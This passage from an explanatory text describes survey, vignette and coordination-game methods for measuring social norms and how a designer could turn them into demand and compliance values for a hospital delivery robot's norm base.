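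The result depends on how the testers sort the examples. Olson gives a boy entering a girls' bathroom as an example of breaking a convention, but many people would call it a violation of privacy and therefore a moral matter. A convention can also become a moral matter. The side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, but once everyone has settled on one side, driving on the other endangers lives. The same is true of stop signs, since other drivers may enter the junction expecting a car to stop.

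Olson raises a deeper objection. The robot's first principles also come from the people who programmed it, so it would be following its designers' opinions instead of the community's. Olson compares this to the theory that acts are right because God commands them, which many philosophers reject, and replies that very abstract principles depend less on the outlook of any one society. That is plausible for a principle such as "do not harm others", but that principle does not settle whether keeping a patient waiting for ten minutes is harmful. The designer has to fill in such details with judgements that people in other societies might dispute.

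The third premise also applies to designers, because a designer's belief in something does not make it right. But it applies equally to everyone else, and people can still criticise the customs they grew up with by giving reasons. A designer can do the same by publishing the robot's principles with the arguments for them, so that nurses and patients can object before the robot starts work on the ward.

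## Survey designs that separate the two

Anyone judging whether a community's demands are justified must first find out what they are. Campaigners against child marriage have a similar task, because they need to know why families follow the practice before they can change it. They often use a knowledge, attitudes and practices survey, which covers what respondents know about a practice, whether they approve of it and whether they follow it. Bicchieri and colleagues object that such surveys usually leave out what respondents believe about each other. If every father privately disliked early marriage but thought his neighbours insisted on it, the survey would show that the practice is common and disliked, but not why it continues. In the office kitchen, the same kind of survey would show that people approve of washing mugs but rarely do it.

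### One question for each belief

Bicchieri and colleagues propose asking at least five questions, which the table gives in shortened form.

| What the question measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | At what age did your daughters marry? |
| Prudential reasons | What does a father gain or lose if his daughter marries early? |
| Empirical expectation | Of 100 married women aged 18 to 25 in your community, how many married before 18? |
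| Personal normative belief | Some girls marry before they are 18. Is this good? |
| Normative expectation | Of 100 men in your community aged 40 or over, how many think this is good? |

The question about prudential reasons helps separate the two meanings of "ought" described earlier. The two questions about other people must match the questions about the respondent, so that researchers can compare people's guesses about others with the truth. If the last question were about whether others think early marriage is a father's *duty*, its answers could not be compared with answers about whether it is *good*. A robot designer who wants to measure demand would have to use "duty" in both questions.

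People may guess carelessly or assume that others share their opinions. Bicchieri and colleagues therefore reward correct guesses, with money in the laboratory and with a pound of dried figs in their proposed village survey. They illustrate this with an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, in which a proposer divided $10 with a responder. The proposer could split the money evenly, keep $8, or flip a coin to choose between those two divisions. If the responder rejected the division, both got nothing. Participants earned $1 for each correct guess about the other side.

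| | Even split | Proposer keeps $8 | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers who chose it | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Responders' average guess | 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Responders who called it fair | 100% | 22% | 52% |
| Proposers' average guess | 100% | 10% | 79% |

Proposers stood to gain from the coin, which gave them $6.50 on average instead of $5, and they greatly overestimated how many responders thought it fair. Responders' guesses about other responders were much closer, at 46%. Rewards therefore don't eliminate wishful thinking, and a hospital shouldn't rely on doctors to estimate how much patients mind waiting. Responders also expected more selfishness than there was, although people in other experiments tended to overestimate good conduct. Because guesses can err in either direction, designers need to check them against what people do instead of always adjusting them the same way.

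Researchers cannot reward respondents for reporting their own views honestly, because they cannot check those views. For embarrassing questions, Bicchieri and colleagues recommend having respondents toss a coin in secret. Those who get tails say yes whatever they think, and those who get heads answer truthfully. If 30% of respondents say no, about 60% of the whole group would have said no if everyone had answered truthfully. The method protects only people who say yes, because anyone who says no must have got heads and answered truthfully, so the question should make yes the embarrassing answer. The coin also adds noise, so the survey in this example would need about three and a half times as many respondents to be as precise as a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

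### Stories that vary what others do and think

Even good answers to all five questions do not show whether people's expectations influence what they do. People expect others to put up umbrellas in the rain, for instance, but that is not why they put up their own. *Diagnosing Norms* suggests asking people what they would do if most others behaved differently. Bicchieri and colleagues think this works poorly for familiar practices, because a father may reply that his neighbours will never change.

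One design uses vignettes, which are short stories about invented people. In one vignette, a respectable family wants its son to marry Mr Badji's daughter, who is 15 and still at school. Some versions say that most girls in the village marry before 16, or that most marry after finishing school. In other versions, the villagers say that a good father puts marriage first, or that he puts education first. Respondents predict what Mr Badji will do and say what he should do. The method relies on respondents imagining themselves in his situation, and on all of them imagining the same situation. If the story doesn't mention his religion, some will assume that he is Muslim and others that he is Hindu.

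Each version mentions either what the villagers do or what they think, but not both, so respondents who read that most girls marry early will probably infer that the villagers approve. A designer can prevent this by stating both facts and varying them independently. For a hospital, the story could be about Priya, a new nurse who has to leave a trolley in the corridor, either in a marked bay or against the wall. The percentages below are invented.

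| Respondents who predict that Priya will use the bay | Colleagues think she should | Colleagues don't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Most colleagues use the bays | 90% | 70% |
| Most colleagues use the wall | 50% | 20% |

In this example, what colleagues do changes the prediction by 40 to 50 percentage points and what they think changes it by 20 to 30, so both matter. If only colleagues' behavior mattered, using the bays would be a convention, and if neither mattered, it would be a custom or a moral rule. A manager could use the result to judge whether nurses would start using the bays if they saw others do so. The result doesn't show how strongly nurses want each other to use the bays, so it can't be used to set the robot's demand value.

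### Paying people to agree

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measure approval with a single question. Respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate." The researchers then pick one action at random and pay a bonus to respondents who gave it the most common rating.

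Suppose Ana, the library visitor who sees nothing wrong with texting, could earn $5 for choosing the most common rating. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be "somewhat inappropriate" and a 10% chance that it will be "very appropriate", which is her own opinion. The first answer would earn her $3.50 on average and the second 50 cents, so she has a reason to report what she thinks the group's standard is.

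Krupka and Weber had 199 people rate how appropriate the actions were in one of two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the divider starts with $10 and may give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the divider may give or take money. Both versions allow the same outcomes. The table shows average ratings, from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate.

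| Divider ends up with | Standard version | Version with taking |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Respondents thought it worse to take money than to withhold it, even when the result was the same. The ratings also helped to predict what 106 other people did when they divided real money. Among those who left the other player with no more than half, 37% split the money evenly in the version with taking, compared with 17% in the standard version. Krupka and Weber modelled the appeal of each action as

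*u* = *β* × (dollars kept) + *γ* × (rating)

and estimated *β* at 0.656 and *γ* at 1.858. Going from the worst rating to the best adds 2 to the rating, so dividers behaved as if this were worth 2*γ*/*β*, or about $5.66.

For a robot, the main difficulty is that an action can be appropriate without being required. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because they feared that respondents would choose it just to match one another. Without that option, somebody rating the act of adding milk to coffee has little choice but to call it appropriate, the same rating they would give to answering a call light. A designer could solve this by also having people rate the omission. They would probably rate leaving the milk out as just as appropriate as adding it, but ignoring a call light as very inappropriate. The gap between the two ratings would then indicate how strongly the action is required.

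Critics have also asked whether people coordinate on something other than approval, such as the first answer on the list or the most common behaviour. *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) tested the method with distracting alternatives and found it robust as long as people had clear expectations about what was appropriate. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Experimental methods*. When norms were unclear, smiling or frowning faces beside the ratings seemed to distort the answers, but a second study did not reproduce the effect. Two other studies used more natural distractions, such as a well-known law or information about what others do, and found no distortion.

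That last result is reassuring, since common behaviour is the distraction that matters most to robot designers. But the method also rewards people for making the same mistake. If every library visitor is like Ana, they will all rate texting as inappropriate and collect the bonus, even though none of them objects to it.

### Which method works better

*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods using 751 Americans. Some played Krupka and Weber's matching game, others simply rated how socially appropriate each action was, and a third group guessed the most common of these ratings. Every method reproduced the finding that taking is judged worse than withholding, and bonuses made no significant difference. About half of those who played the matching game for money misunderstood it at first. The simple ratings showed the largest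 difference between the two versions of the dictator game and best predicted how people had divided the money in the original experiment.

Other evidence favours the matching game. In *Measuring Norms*, Bogliacino, Aycinena and Kimbrough compared it with a new method of their own and with a two-step method, in which people give their own view and then guess other people's. According to Charness and colleagues, all three methods identified norms that other evidence had established, but the matching game predicted behaviour best. The two-step method can also indicate a norm where none exists, because it may force people to name a best action when they think all the actions are equally acceptable.

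These tests matter less for robots because the best predictor of conduct may not be the best measure of approval. In the office kitchen, the number of mugs already in the sink might be a better predictor of what people do than any opinion. Most of the tests also used games about dividing money, for which people have unusually clear norms. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that givers, recipients and uninvolved people reported the same norms in such a game. Proposers and responders disagreed about the coin flip, where it was less clear what was fair.

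For a robot survey, simple questions without bonuses are probably good enough to begin with. Charness and colleagues report that bonuses improve answers modestly, and help most when respondents have a selfish reason to answer inaccurately. They also report that people draw on their own group's standards only when reminded that they belong to it. A hospital survey should therefore specify whether its questions are about the standards of nurses, doctors or patients.

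Newer designs let respondents show when they think a group is divided. In one, respondents spread 100 tokens over the four ratings and earn more for each token they put on the most popular rating. In another, they draw a separate profile for each norm they think exists. Participants using this design reported four or five different views on average, even for simple money games. Both designs are harder to explain than a yes-or-no question.

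### Quick questions

A robot designer who needs answers about hundreds of actions cannot write a story about each one. Simpler questions can separate whether people follow a norm from whether they demand that others follow it, but each type of question has a weakness.

| Method | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "Out of ten people here, how many do this?" | Empirical expectation | Guesses can be wrong in either direction |
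| "Would anyone object if someone didn't do this?" | Whether there is any demand | One fussy colleague is enough for a yes, and nobody may dare to object to a senior doctor |
| "Do you suggest, expect or require this of your colleagues, or none of these?" | Strength of the respondent's own demand | People may claim higher standards than they hold |
| Watching and counting | Compliance rate | People may behave better when they notice the observer |

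The question about objections distinguishes milk in coffee from waiting in line. It works best as a filter, so that respondents grade only the actions that pass it. The third question includes "of your colleagues" so that respondents don't read "expect" as a prediction. An observer should count the occasions for an act as well as the acts themselves, as in the example of the burning ward.

### Learning from corrections

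In 2020 Malle and colleagues proposed a Norm Learning Game to improve a norm base after the first survey. The robot receives a task, such as taking medication to a patient's room, and proposes a series of actions. People from the community where it will work then correct the plan, at first in writing and later in virtual reality, where the robot's mistakes cannot hurt anyone. They can point out that it misjudged the setting, missed a norm ("Here, you also have to…") or got its priorities wrong ("It's more important to…"). The researchers had not yet fully tested the game when they published the proposal.

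A correction may express a demand or only a preference. Malle and colleagues criticise other learning methods for confusing personal preferences with community norms. Their robot would look for patterns across all its teachers and ask about inconsistencies, which should expose one person's whim but would not expose a preference that many people share. If ten nurses in a row tell the robot to add milk to their coffee, their corrections are consistent, and the robot may store a duty to add milk. It could avoid this by asking, "Would it be wrong to leave it out, or do you just like it that way?"

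Corrections about priorities are also ambiguous. A nurse who tells the robot to announce itself before entering a room may mean that the announcement matters more than speed, or only that the robot should announce itself and then enter. None of the three kinds of correction concerns how many people follow a norm, so the game can refine the demand values but not the compliance rates.

### A hospital corridor

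The following question set for a delivery robot combines these methods. Most of the evidence for them comes from people answering questions about other people, so applying them to a robot is an extrapolation. Tan and colleagues tried learning from corrections on a real robot, which they taught about ownership. Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm has processed real survey answers, but those answers were about what people are allowed to do, and no robot acted on them.

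Nurses on the ward answer these questions about leaving a trolley in the corridor.

1. The last time you left a trolley here, did you put it in a marked bay?
2. Out of ten nurses who leave a trolley here, how many use a bay?
3. Do you suggest, expect or require that other nurses use a bay, or none of these?
4. Out of ten nurses, how many would say that they expect or require it?
5. If a nurse leaves a trolley against the wall, who is worse off?
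6. Would your answer to question 3 be different for a robot?

Questions 2 and 4 match questions 1 and 3, so the designer can check the guesses. Question 5 separates a demand from friendly advice, since a trolley against the wall mainly inconveniences other people. Question 6 is necessary because nurses may hold a robot to a stricter standard than they hold each other. Patients also use the corridor, so they should answer reworded versions of questions 3 and 6.

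An observer then counts what nurses do on 50 occasions. The table shows invented results for 20 nurses and three actions.

| | Make way for a bed | Put trolleys in a bay | Greet people in passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses observed doing it | 49 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Average guess (question 2) | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| Require it | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Expect it | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Suggest it | 0 | 2 | 9 |
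| None of these | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Average guess of how many expect or require it (question 4) | 95% | 45% | 20% |
| **Compliance entry** | **0.98** | **0.28** | **0.82** |
| **Demand entry** | **0.92** | **0.73** | **0.24** |

The compliance entry comes from the observer's count. For the demand entry, the designer needs a number for each word. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ratings from Malle's study of norm strength give 0.44 for "suggest", 0.79 for "expect" and 0.93 for "require". The demand for using the bays is then

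(8 × 0.93 + 8 × 0.79 + 2 × 0.44 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 0.73

The designer should also keep the individual answers, because the same average could come from a group that agrees or from one that is sharply divided.

The demand entry uses the nurses' own demands (question 3) rather than their guesses about each other (question 4), because common behaviour distorts those guesses more than it distorts people's own views. In this example, 16 of the 20 nurses (80%) expect or require the use of bays, but on average they guess that only 45% do.

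In Malle and colleagues' formula, the trolley norm's community is now the nurses, its context is leaving a trolley in the corridor, and its action is using a bay. Its demand is 0.73 and its prevalence is 0.28. If efficiency has a force of 0.3, a robot in a hurry will skip the greeting but still put its trolley in a bay. It can use the prevalence to plan its route, since about seven trolleys in ten will be in the way.
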